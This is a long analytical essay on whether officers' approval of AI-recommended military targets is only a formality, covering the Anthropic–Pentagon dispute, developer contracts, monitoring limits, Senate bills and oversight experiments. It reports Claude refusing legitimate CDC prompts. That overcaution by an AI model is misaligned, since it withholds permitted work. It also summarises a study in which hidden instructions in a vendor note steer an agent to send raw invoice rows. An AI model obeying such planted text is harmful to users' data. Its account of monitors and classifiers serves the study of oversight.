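In a conscientious unit, four flags out of five would be wrong. Acting on them makes sense only if a correct flag prevents more than about four times as much harm as a false one causes. Asking for a second look at a target such as a warehouse, which will still be there tomorrow, could easily meet that standard. Blocking an interceptor launch while a missile is incoming would fail it, and systems with only seconds to respond should not have such a pause built in.

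A target can also be valid even though its approval was nominal. If the software is right about 97 percent of its targets, only three or four of the 120 correct flags in the middle row involve bad targets. An agent that declined to continue in all 160 flagged cases would mostly block lawful strikes. If a second officer instead spent five minutes on each of the 160 files, the check would take a little over 13 hours and might save everyone in three or four wrongly chosen buildings.

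The missed cases are also dangerous because commanders who know that the agent flags careless reviews may treat the absence of a flag as a sign that somebody has checked the target. In the middle row, 80 of the 840 approvals that pass without a flag are nominal.

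## What have AI developers promised, and what can they detect?

Companies that supply language models to the Pentagon have publicly promised limits on how the military may use them. The best-known promises, from Anthropic and OpenAI, came out of a dispute in early 2026 over whether a supplier may set such limits. They mainly cover weapons that act without a person, and barely cover cases where a person approves a target without judging it.

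### The dispute over Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

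In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. If Amodei didn't, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening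 to treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which lets the government keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. The government had never before publicly applied it to an American company, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. The Pentagon formalized the designation in early March under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

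In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that stopped agencies from enforcing the president's order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as writing that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and set aside the designation under the first law.

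Anthropic lost in Washington, where the federal appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation under the second law and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law, from 2018, defines a supply-chain risk more broadly than the first. The majority also disagreed with Judge Lin about the motive, at least for this designation. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

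Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation was therefore still in force going into December 2026. Vincent reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified work had already moved off Anthropic's models.

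### Why a hurried approval doesn't cross Anthropic's line

In his February statement, Amodei describes fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. By that description, an officer who approves a target every six seconds is still in the loop. Amodei also supports partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine.

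A week later, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that no private company should be involved in "operational decision-making", and that the two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". How long an officer spends on a target file is an operational matter on any ordinary reading, so Anthropic's exception doesn't cover nominal approval.

Anthropic's terms use the phrase "lethal autonomous warfare", which is vaguer than Amodei's definition. Someone could argue that a campaign is effectively autonomous if its officers approve every recommendation, though that is hard to reconcile with either of Amodei's statements.

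But Anthropic's reasons for the exception also apply to approval that is only a formality. Amodei argued that current models are too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that professional troops show every day. If a reviewer isn't using that judgment, the model's mistakes go uncaught, just as they would without a reviewer. To act on this concern, however, Anthropic would have to find out how a headquarters runs its reviews, which comes close to the operational role that Amodei rejected.

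One of the Pentagon's stated reasons for the designation was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports in the case linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to that use. Another supplier could easily conclude from this that it shouldn't ask how officers approve strikes.

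### What OpenAI's contract covers

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's announcement, and published part of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses of its technology that the company forbids: spying on Americans en masse, directing autonomous weapons, and automating high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores.

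The contract language on weapons is narrower than the red line. It allows the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes, and bars using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no other rule requires human control, this clause doesn't either. The same passage cites Directive 3000.09, which calls for appropriate human judgment, but that standard doesn't make clear when a weapon needs human control.

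Under the rest of the clause, the system may not "assume" other high-stakes decisions if the same laws and policies require a person to approve them. This is closer to the problem of nominal approval, but its effect depends on what "assume" means. On a formal reading, the system assumes a decision only when no authorised person approves it, so a click is enough to comply, while on a more demanding reading it has also assumed the decision if the officer would have approved anything it recommended.

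The demanding reading fits the clause's purpose better, since there is little point in requiring approval if it can be a formality. But the formal reading is closer to the wording, which mentions approval and sets no conditions about time, information or attention. The Pentagon also decides how to apply the clause from day to day, and it has little reason to choose the more restrictive reading.

Even the demanding reading covers only decisions that law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires a person to approve. The legal duty to verify targets doesn't specify an approval step. A local commander's orders may well specify one, but it is unclear whether those orders count as "Department policy".

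Here is how the published terms seem to apply to four cases:

| Case | Anthropic's exception | OpenAI's published clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model selects and engages targets alone, where policy requires human control | Barred | Barred |
| A model selects and engages targets alone, where no rule requires human control | Barred | Not barred by this clause |
| A model ranks targets, and an officer checks each one | Allowed | Allowed |
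| A model ranks targets, and an officer approves each one unread | Allowed | Allowed on the formal reading |

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons as they exist today, so that later changes can't weaken its protections. The only weapons policy dated in the published passage is Directive 3000.09, which is cited in a sentence about testing. The condition about human control has no date, although unpublished parts of the contract may add one. On 2 March the company published more language on domestic surveillance, but nothing more on human approval.

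Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted by The Intercept (2026), raised the possibility that OpenAI knew its red lines were "fake" and wanted them for publicity. He also suggested that the company and the Pentagon might understand the same contract differently. If OpenAI took human approval to mean a judgment and the Pentagon took it to mean a signature, both could sincerely say that the military was keeping to the terms even when approval was nominal.

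### Can OpenAI verify its red lines?

OpenAI says its protections go beyond the contract. It runs its models only in the cloud, keeps control of its "safety stack" (the safeguards around the model), and has staff with security clearances working with the government. It claims this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating its own classifiers. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but he later apologised for its tone and said the memo didn't reflect his considered views.

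Cloud-only deployment keeps the models off "edge devices", such as computers on board drones. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on such a device. This argument is reasonable for a drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, but weaker for a weapon with a reliable connection, which could in principle receive instructions from a data centre.

Approving targets in planning software involves neither kind of weapon. A language model running in a data centre can summarise a target file, an officer can click "approve" at a desk, and the software can then send fire orders to a gun that contains no AI. Keeping models off weapons does not affect how carefully that officer reads the file.

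Running in the cloud does let OpenAI put classifiers on the text that goes into and out of its models. They could pick up some signs of nominal approval:

- software that asks the model itself to approve or refuse a target
- an officer who asks the model to write reasons for an approval already given
- approvals that the software reports back to the model a few seconds apart

The deployer's own logs might miss an officer's request for a model to supply reasons. If the officer pastes the model's explanation into a target file, an auditor may not realise that a model wrote it, but a classifier could have processed the request. Flagging these requests would also produce false alarms, since careful officers may ask a model to tidy up their notes.

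In the more common case, the officer approves the file in another window and no text about the decision goes back to the model, so a classifier can't detect anything about the review. OpenAI presents its classifiers as a way to check that its red lines aren't crossed, and a classifier trained to recognise surveillance requests or autonomous weapons wouldn't be much use for spotting tired officers. To train one to do that, the company would need examples of careless and careful reviews, which it could get only with the military's help.

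Staff with security clearances could fill part of this gap. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports, based on contract documents obtained by The Intercept, that OpenAI will embed engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region. An engineer there might know how many people approve targets, and the company's systems might show how many target files went through the model. These two numbers together would give a rough upper limit on the average time per review.

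This calculation could show that careful review was impossible, but whoever did it would need permission to combine the two numbers and someone to report them to. OpenAI's published account doesn't mention either. The engineers' main job is to help the military use the system. OpenAI describes its safety researchers as "in the loop", which seems to mean that they help improve the system over time, since nothing suggests that they review strikes.

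The Intercept found that the 27 February agreement also contains a section on "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. That section might give OpenAI substantial powers or almost none. OpenAI says publicly that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. To end it over nominal approvals, the company would first have to detect them and then show that they broke a clause that, on its most natural reading, allows them.

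### What Anthropic could see on classified networks

The best public evidence of how much a developer can see of military use comes from Anthropic's lawsuits. Ordinary versions of Claude have safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Claude Gov had a weaker safeguard that recorded a risk score for each prompt. It couldn't block anything or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts.

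Anthropic also could not change or switch off a model it had already delivered. A deployed model stays as it is until someone replaces it, and the Pentagon and the cloud companies test the replacement first, without Anthropic's supervision. Judge Lin described the limits on military use as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company made the same points in its appeal in Washington, where it denied having any "kill switch".

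These facts come mainly from Anthropic's own declarations, and the company had a strong interest in showing that it couldn't interfere. The government had an equally strong interest in proving that Anthropic could, but it offered no evidence against the declarations. It also backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed systems.

Anthropic was therefore in a very poor position to detect approval that was only a formality. It couldn't read the model's inputs, let alone find out how long an officer spent on a file. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used the company's tools in the strike on the Minab school, he said he did not know.

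A developer can still influence a model before deployment. The appeals court in Washington emphasised that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't use models that remain "trapped in amber". A developer can use this influence to impose a model-side constraint, which is a limit built into the model's training or the filters around it rather than into a contract or a law. Anthropic could, for instance, train a future model to give the date of every photograph it describes, but that wouldn't show whether anyone read the date.

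### The terms for Google, xAI and OpenAI's military models

Less is known about the other suppliers. Google and xAI accepted the "all lawful use" term for GenAI.mil and removed some restrictions from their models, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. OpenAI also accepted the term but offered the public version of ChatGPT, with its usual guardrails. GenAI.mil is unclassified, but Google and xAI later reached separate agreements for classified networks. The government has not released those agreements, so the lack of an oversight section in the companies' published papers is weak evidence of what the companies can see now.

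| Developer | Public terms on weapons | What it can see on classified networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, before its exclusion | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | No prompts and no risk scores |
| OpenAI | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where other rules require human control | It says it runs classifiers, but what they record isn't public |
| Google | "All lawful use" on GenAI.mil; classified terms unreleased | Not public |
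| xAI | "All lawful use" on GenAI.mil; classified terms unreleased | Not public |

The Pentagon may also want models that object less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a draft, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon denies that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew that statement.

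Asking for fewer refusals can be reasonable. The public version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise drone strikes, and a military planner would find such a model useless for that task. But a model trained to refuse as little as possible might also be less likely to stop when a file contains signs that nobody has checked the target.

The original July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, gave the developers some ways to learn about military practice. The companies could receive test data and briefings on operational missions, and they had to forecast risks and take part in tabletop exercises, in which people act out a realistic scenario. Such an exercise could include a planted error and a hurried reviewer, but the published descriptions don't mention one that does.

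Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. Her objection applies strongly when human approval is a formality, because a developer that found officers approving everything its model recommended would have found a problem with one of its best customers. That finding might also lead the customer to buy less.

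Using several suppliers makes detection harder still. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever supplied it, and now wanted several. This protects the military if one model falls behind. But if one company's model translates the intercepted messages in a target file and another's writes the summary, neither company processes the whole file. If the military runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the supplier may see nothing.

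### Should a supplier have a veto?

The government's main argument is one of democratic authority, since voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but do not elect an AI company's executives. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the argument more carefully. It accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that a company may not become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

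That objection is serious because the Pentagon depended on Claude. The president's order gave the department six months to phase the model out, and a supplier that is hard to replace has more power than an ordinary seller. Some critics of military AI share the worry. Khlaaf also told The Intercept that private companies shouldn't settle questions about warfare that are a state's responsibility.

Anthropic's supporters can reply that the company set its conditions in advance, in a contract the Pentagon was free to reject. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, but held that this didn't entitle it to punish the one it turned down. The Pentagon's switch to several suppliers also leaves each with much less of a veto.

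The argument about authority is weaker against detection than against a veto. A company that noticed 1,000 approvals in an hour and reported the number to the Pentagon's own lawyers wouldn't have decided anything about the war. Elected officials might have more control over the military if they knew which approvals were a formality. Reporting to Congress or the press would be harder to defend as part of a supplier's role, especially if the report revealed secret information.

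The government's other main concern is reliability in war. In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its model in the middle of an operation. He also claimed that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this referred to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Nobody defending a base against incoming missiles could wait for such a call. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over the decision chain beyond its usage policy.

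Restrictions have sometimes got in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Nothing in the court record suggests that the agency thought the restrictions were malicious. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, but a similar delay in a battle could lead to deaths.

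The appeals court gave this concern more weight than Judge Lin did. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The Pentagon replaced Claude with models that are equally hard to predict. If unpredictability is the danger, officers need to check those models' recommendations carefully before approving them, and the Pentagon has its own strong reason to find out whether they do.

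Secrecy is another obstacle. Prompts about targets can reveal what the military knows and where it will strike next, so every outsider who can read them adds risk. The Pentagon can reduce that risk by vetting people, as it did before giving Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. But cleared staff can't freely tell the public, or even most of their colleagues, what they have learned. A company could therefore know that approvals had become a formality but be unable to say so.

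A monitor that couldn't intervene would avoid much of the concern about reliability, because it couldn't stop an operation. The Pentagon had already used such a monitor in Claude Gov, where a safeguard recorded risk scores without blocking anything. However, it scored prompts rather than reviewers, and Anthropic couldn't read the results.

Since September, a supplier that asks for more than this has had to consider the appeals court's majority ruling that a company can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive, because the definition depends on what the company does to its product. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law covers deliberate subversion, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of a contractor's restrictions. She added that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Vincent reported in October that seventeen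 former officials from both parties supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". On the majority's broad reading, even OpenAI's freedom to update its classifiers might count against the company if the Pentagon came to dislike what they blocked.

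## What could developers and governments require?

After the appeals court's ruling, a supplier that insists on monitoring how officers approve strikes takes a commercial risk. The supplier can still change some of what its software shows those officers, and the military and Congress can change almost everything else about the review.

| Measure | How it works | Who could impose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
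| Own view first | The reviewer records what the evidence shows before the screen reveals the machine's label | The company that builds the screen, or the military through its contract |
| Written reasons | The reviewer names the facts behind the decision | The military, or Congress by law |
| Contrary evidence and data age | The screen gives the likeliest innocent explanation and the date of each source | The model's developer in part, and the company that builds the screen |
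| Workload cap | The software stops opening files for a reviewer after a set number per shift | The military, or Congress by law |
| Second reviewer | Another person decides without knowing the first decision | The military |
| Retained logs | The system keeps times, refusals and the sources the reviewer opened | The military, or Congress by law |
| Outside audit | People from outside the command re-examine a sample of files | Congress, or the Pentagon's own inspectors |

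### What the reviewer sees before deciding

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept a machine's advice. For example, people had to make their own decision before seeing the advice, or had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation next to the advice, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A headquarters that adopted one should expect complaints and pressure to switch it off when staff are busy, and the company that supplies the language model couldn't prevent the headquarters from switching it off.

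What the approval screen shows matters too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse the actions of an AI agent doing office work. In their main example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

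A target file can be misleading in much the same way. The coordinates, the weapon and the no-strike check may all look fine even though the label on the building comes from a ten-year-old database entry.

Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of what the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the third but combined them to state the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The gap in the table below is the share of bad actions refused minus the share of good ones refused, as in the refusal test.

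| Screen | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Gap | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 37 points | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 47 points | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55 points | 39 seconds |
| Consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 62 points | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the information. The difference between the last two screens could be chance, since only 20 people used each one. Hossain and colleagues' adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer bad approvals, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The statement of consequences made no difference when the violation depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with each screen. This is discouraging for targeting, where a wrong label may pass through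 several databases before anyone sees it.

Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the bad actions. Half the actions they saw were bad, and reviewers who rarely see a bad file would probably do worse. A confident but wrong statement could also cause the automation bias it is supposed to reduce, so Hossain and colleagues link every claim to the events behind it and show where evidence is missing.

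Old data is easier to deal with, because a rule about it needn't depend on anyone's attention. The software could block approval of any building as a target if its newest image is more than, say, 30 days old. At Minab the visible changes were about a decade old, so almost any limit would have forced somebody to look again. The rule would have to count from the date of the photograph, because if it counted from the last edit to the database, correcting a spelling mistake would make an old entry look new.

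### Time, staff and standing rules

The two screens with the most information took people at least twice as long as the simplest one, so they would help little in a headquarters that allows 20 seconds per file. A workload cap would address that time pressure directly. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, the cap for a 12-hour shift is 24 files, and the software could block the twenty-fifth. A minimum waiting time is easier to evade than a cap because it can run for forty files at once. A commander who wanted more strikes would have to find more reviewers or sign a waiver. Defences against incoming missiles would need an exemption.

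The evidence for capping the number of target files is indirect. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and airport screeners got worse after ten minutes of heavy work. Neither finding shows what the cap should be or proves that it would restore people's attention.

People may also dislike checking everything, even when the job calls for it. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 answers on student tests, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases, and they wanted a clear role and colleagues to consult. The workshops produced no error rates,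 so they don't show which approach catches more mistakes. In targeting, concentrating on borderline cases would have missed the school in Minab, whose file apparently didn't look borderline.

A second human reviewer helps only if the two people make different mistakes. If each independently misses half of the targets that should be rejected, a quarter get through instead of half. But in the flight simulations described earlier, two-person crews missed as many events as people working alone. The second reviewer should therefore use different sources and not know what the first decided. At half an hour per review, reviewing 1,000 targets twice takes 1,000 person-hours instead of 500, so a headquarters might reserve second reviews for homes and other places where civilians are likely to be.

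Requiring written reasons would be much easier, but there is little evidence that it works. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in the experiment, and being asked for a reason is a mild form of accountability. The console could at least prompt the reviewer for a fact that is missing from the machine's summary and can be found only by opening the evidence.

Commanders could also save reviewers' time by deciding whole classes of cases in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes the civilian experiment mentioned earlier, in which 113 people supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, and a second decided only on those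 that an automated reviewer passed to them. The third group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each kind, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40 percent of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60 percent for those who decided case by case. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points (95 percent interval 8.1 to 32.1). Few of the unwanted actions got through because of a permissive rule. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved 133 of the 199 unwanted actions they were asked about (67 percent, compared with 40 percent in the case-by-case group).

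Yan doesn't establish why. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the third group. Still, the result is a reason for caution about plans to move human judgment to an earlier stage. An officer whose commander has already ruled out hospitals and schools could easily assume that anything reaching the screen has passed the important checks.

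### Logs and outside audits

Logs let an investigator find out later how a reviewer reached a decision, though they don't improve the decision at the time. A useful log would record the version of each model, when the reviewer opened and closed the file, what other sources they opened, and what they decided. It would include refusals and files that expired in the queue. It should also keep a copy of what the screen showed, because software updates may make the display impossible to reconstruct six months later.

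The platform's developer can make it record all this, but the military decides how long to keep the records and who may read them. A language-model supplier could ask in its contract for totals, such as the number of recommendations, refusals and reviews that took less than a minute. Totals reveal much less about targets than the prompts do, though they still show the pace of a campaign.

Someone outside the command should do some of the checking. Airport screeners scored better on planted images than in covert tests, and a headquarters that relied only on its own scores might similarly overestimate its performance. Outside auditors would need security clearances, access to sources beyond the original file, and a budget that the audited command doesn't control.

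### The 2027 defence bill

Congress came closest to requiring some of this in its annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to approve a version for 2027 and send it to the full Senate, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. The table of contents of *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) lists sections on human oversight of the use of force and on "derived sourcing requirements" for AI outputs.

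The committee's text, summarized in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require the Pentagon to ensure that its personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to record the data and logic used to select targets, and let people supervise them and stop an attack. The Pentagon would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Operational Test and Evaluation office would check that systems work as expected in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's own budget request for that year would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

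Most of the text follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee also took substantial parts from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kelly's original wording on records is especially useful for judging approvals because it covers "human operator actions" as well as target data and decision logic. Without operator actions, the records could show why the software proposed a building but not whether anyone opened the photograph. The Arms Control Association's summary doesn't mention operator actions.

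Kelly's bill would also require the repository to include cases where AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". If a reviewer refused to approve a school mislabelled as a target, the case would be reported, and Congress would get a classified briefing on trends in these reports at least twice a year. But people can report only the errors they notice. A unit that approved every target without reviewing it would report no near misses, so it might look like the safest in the command.

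Several other senators offered their own bills. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have banned AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, whereas the committee banned it only from the decision to launch or detonate them. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. This matters here because the Pentagon's directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous when an operator selects its targets.

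The House committee's draft applies most clearly to software like Maven. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the Pentagon would have to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. The draft mentions target development but leaves the content of the guidelines to the Pentagon.

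The Pentagon can also rewrite its own rules. On 5 June President Trump ordered it to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deploying AI quickly and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer note that Kelly's provision, if it became law, would effectively override that order by keeping humans in the kill chain.

According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, the full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October, but the Senate's version was still the committee's text. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits. Congress usually finishes this bill in December, so the outcome was probably still undecided at the start of that month. Negotiators from the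 two chambers can drop any provision that only one chamber has passed.

### Could approval stay a formality under the bill?

Suppose a headquarters has trained reviewers, a stop button, complete logs, and a screen that shows the sources behind each recommendation, but one of its officers approves a target every six seconds without opening any of the sources. The headquarters could probably still claim to comply with nearly every requirement in the Senate text.

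The word "exercise" would be the headquarters' main difficulty. The directive requires a design that allows human judgment, while the Senate text requires personnel to exercise it, and an officer who reads nothing arguably doesn't. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the text also bans autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". But the Coons–Reed bill defines only two levels, which sort weapons by whether they pose little risk to life or more if they fail. Neither level sets a standard for how carefully a person must review a target.

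Kelly's bill has a similar gap in its central term, "ultimate human responsibility". It defines the term as a commander's or operator's "ability" to exercise informed human agency, and the six-second officer has that ability even if they don't use it. Many of the bill's design requirements, including the one on records, also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

The Coons–Reed bill might not cover the headquarters' software. It exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and the military could say that software which only recommends targets is not a weapon. But the bill repeatedly covers any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as weapons, so lawyers could argue either way. A safety verification under the bill lasts three years and extends to any "substantially similar variant", so a new language model might enter the system without being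 verified again, even if its more confident summaries made the people reviewing targets less careful.

The records are probably the most valuable part of the proposals, if they cover what reviewers do. An inspector could then discover the six-second approvals, even though no clause sets a minimum standard for them. To forbid such approvals, Congress would need a requirement that someone can fail. Kelly's bill would make the testing office publish standards that include how well people and machines perform together, and those standards could set the minimum share of planted errors that reviewers must catch. But the bill requires standards only for autonomous weapons, so they would have to be extended to decision-support software. The 2026 defence act, already in force, requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but that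 needn't involve testing the people who check them.

### A second model as the reviewer

If people are bad at noticing rare errors, the military could use another model to catch them. Anthropic's classifier caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands in its experiment, far more than the human testers did. Hossain and colleagues also built an automatic monitor that tracks each file's history and compares it with the user's instructions. It caught 107 of 120 violations, also 89 percent, and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. When the monitor could block actions, two AI agents carried out harmful actions in 6 and 7 of 120 attacks, down from 52 and 58.

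The monitor is ordinary tracking software, so its success doesn't show that a second language model would do as well. The monitor also had a complete record of what the agent had done. When the researchers removed part of that record, it caught 64 percent of violations spread over several steps, down from 86 percent. Wartime records usually have gaps, and an enemy will try to create more.

Yan's experiment with standing rules offers some evidence about language models, because the second group's automated reviewer was a Claude model. It referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, along with three legitimate ones, but the participants approved the unwanted actions in 142 of 308 cases. This may be partly because the prompts didn't give the model's reasons or recommend an answer. Even so, a second model that can only ask a person to look again loses much of its value if the person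 then approves the action anyway.

In targeting, there is also rarely a quick, independent way to learn which answers were right. Researchers can calculate a catch rate for dangerous commands because they wrote the commands. A military may not learn for months whether the building it hit was a depot, so it couldn't easily measure the second model's catch rate or notice that an update had lowered it. It could test the model on old cases, but only those where somebody eventually discovered the truth, and these may be the easier ones.

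Two models may also make the same mistakes. This happened even between people and software in Anthropic's experiment. The testers blocked 14.6 percent of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5.2 percent of those it missed, so the second check was weaker where the first had failed. Two language models trained on similar data may have more mistakes in common.

In targeting, the bigger problem may be that both models read the same file. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 recommendations are bad and a second model catches 89 percent of errors, missing about three. If half of the 30 come from an outdated database that both models rely on, the second model misses all 15 of those and about two of the others, or about 17 in total. Using a second model from another company wouldn't catch the 15 database errors, but giving the second model yesterday's satellite image might, even if both models came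 from the same company.

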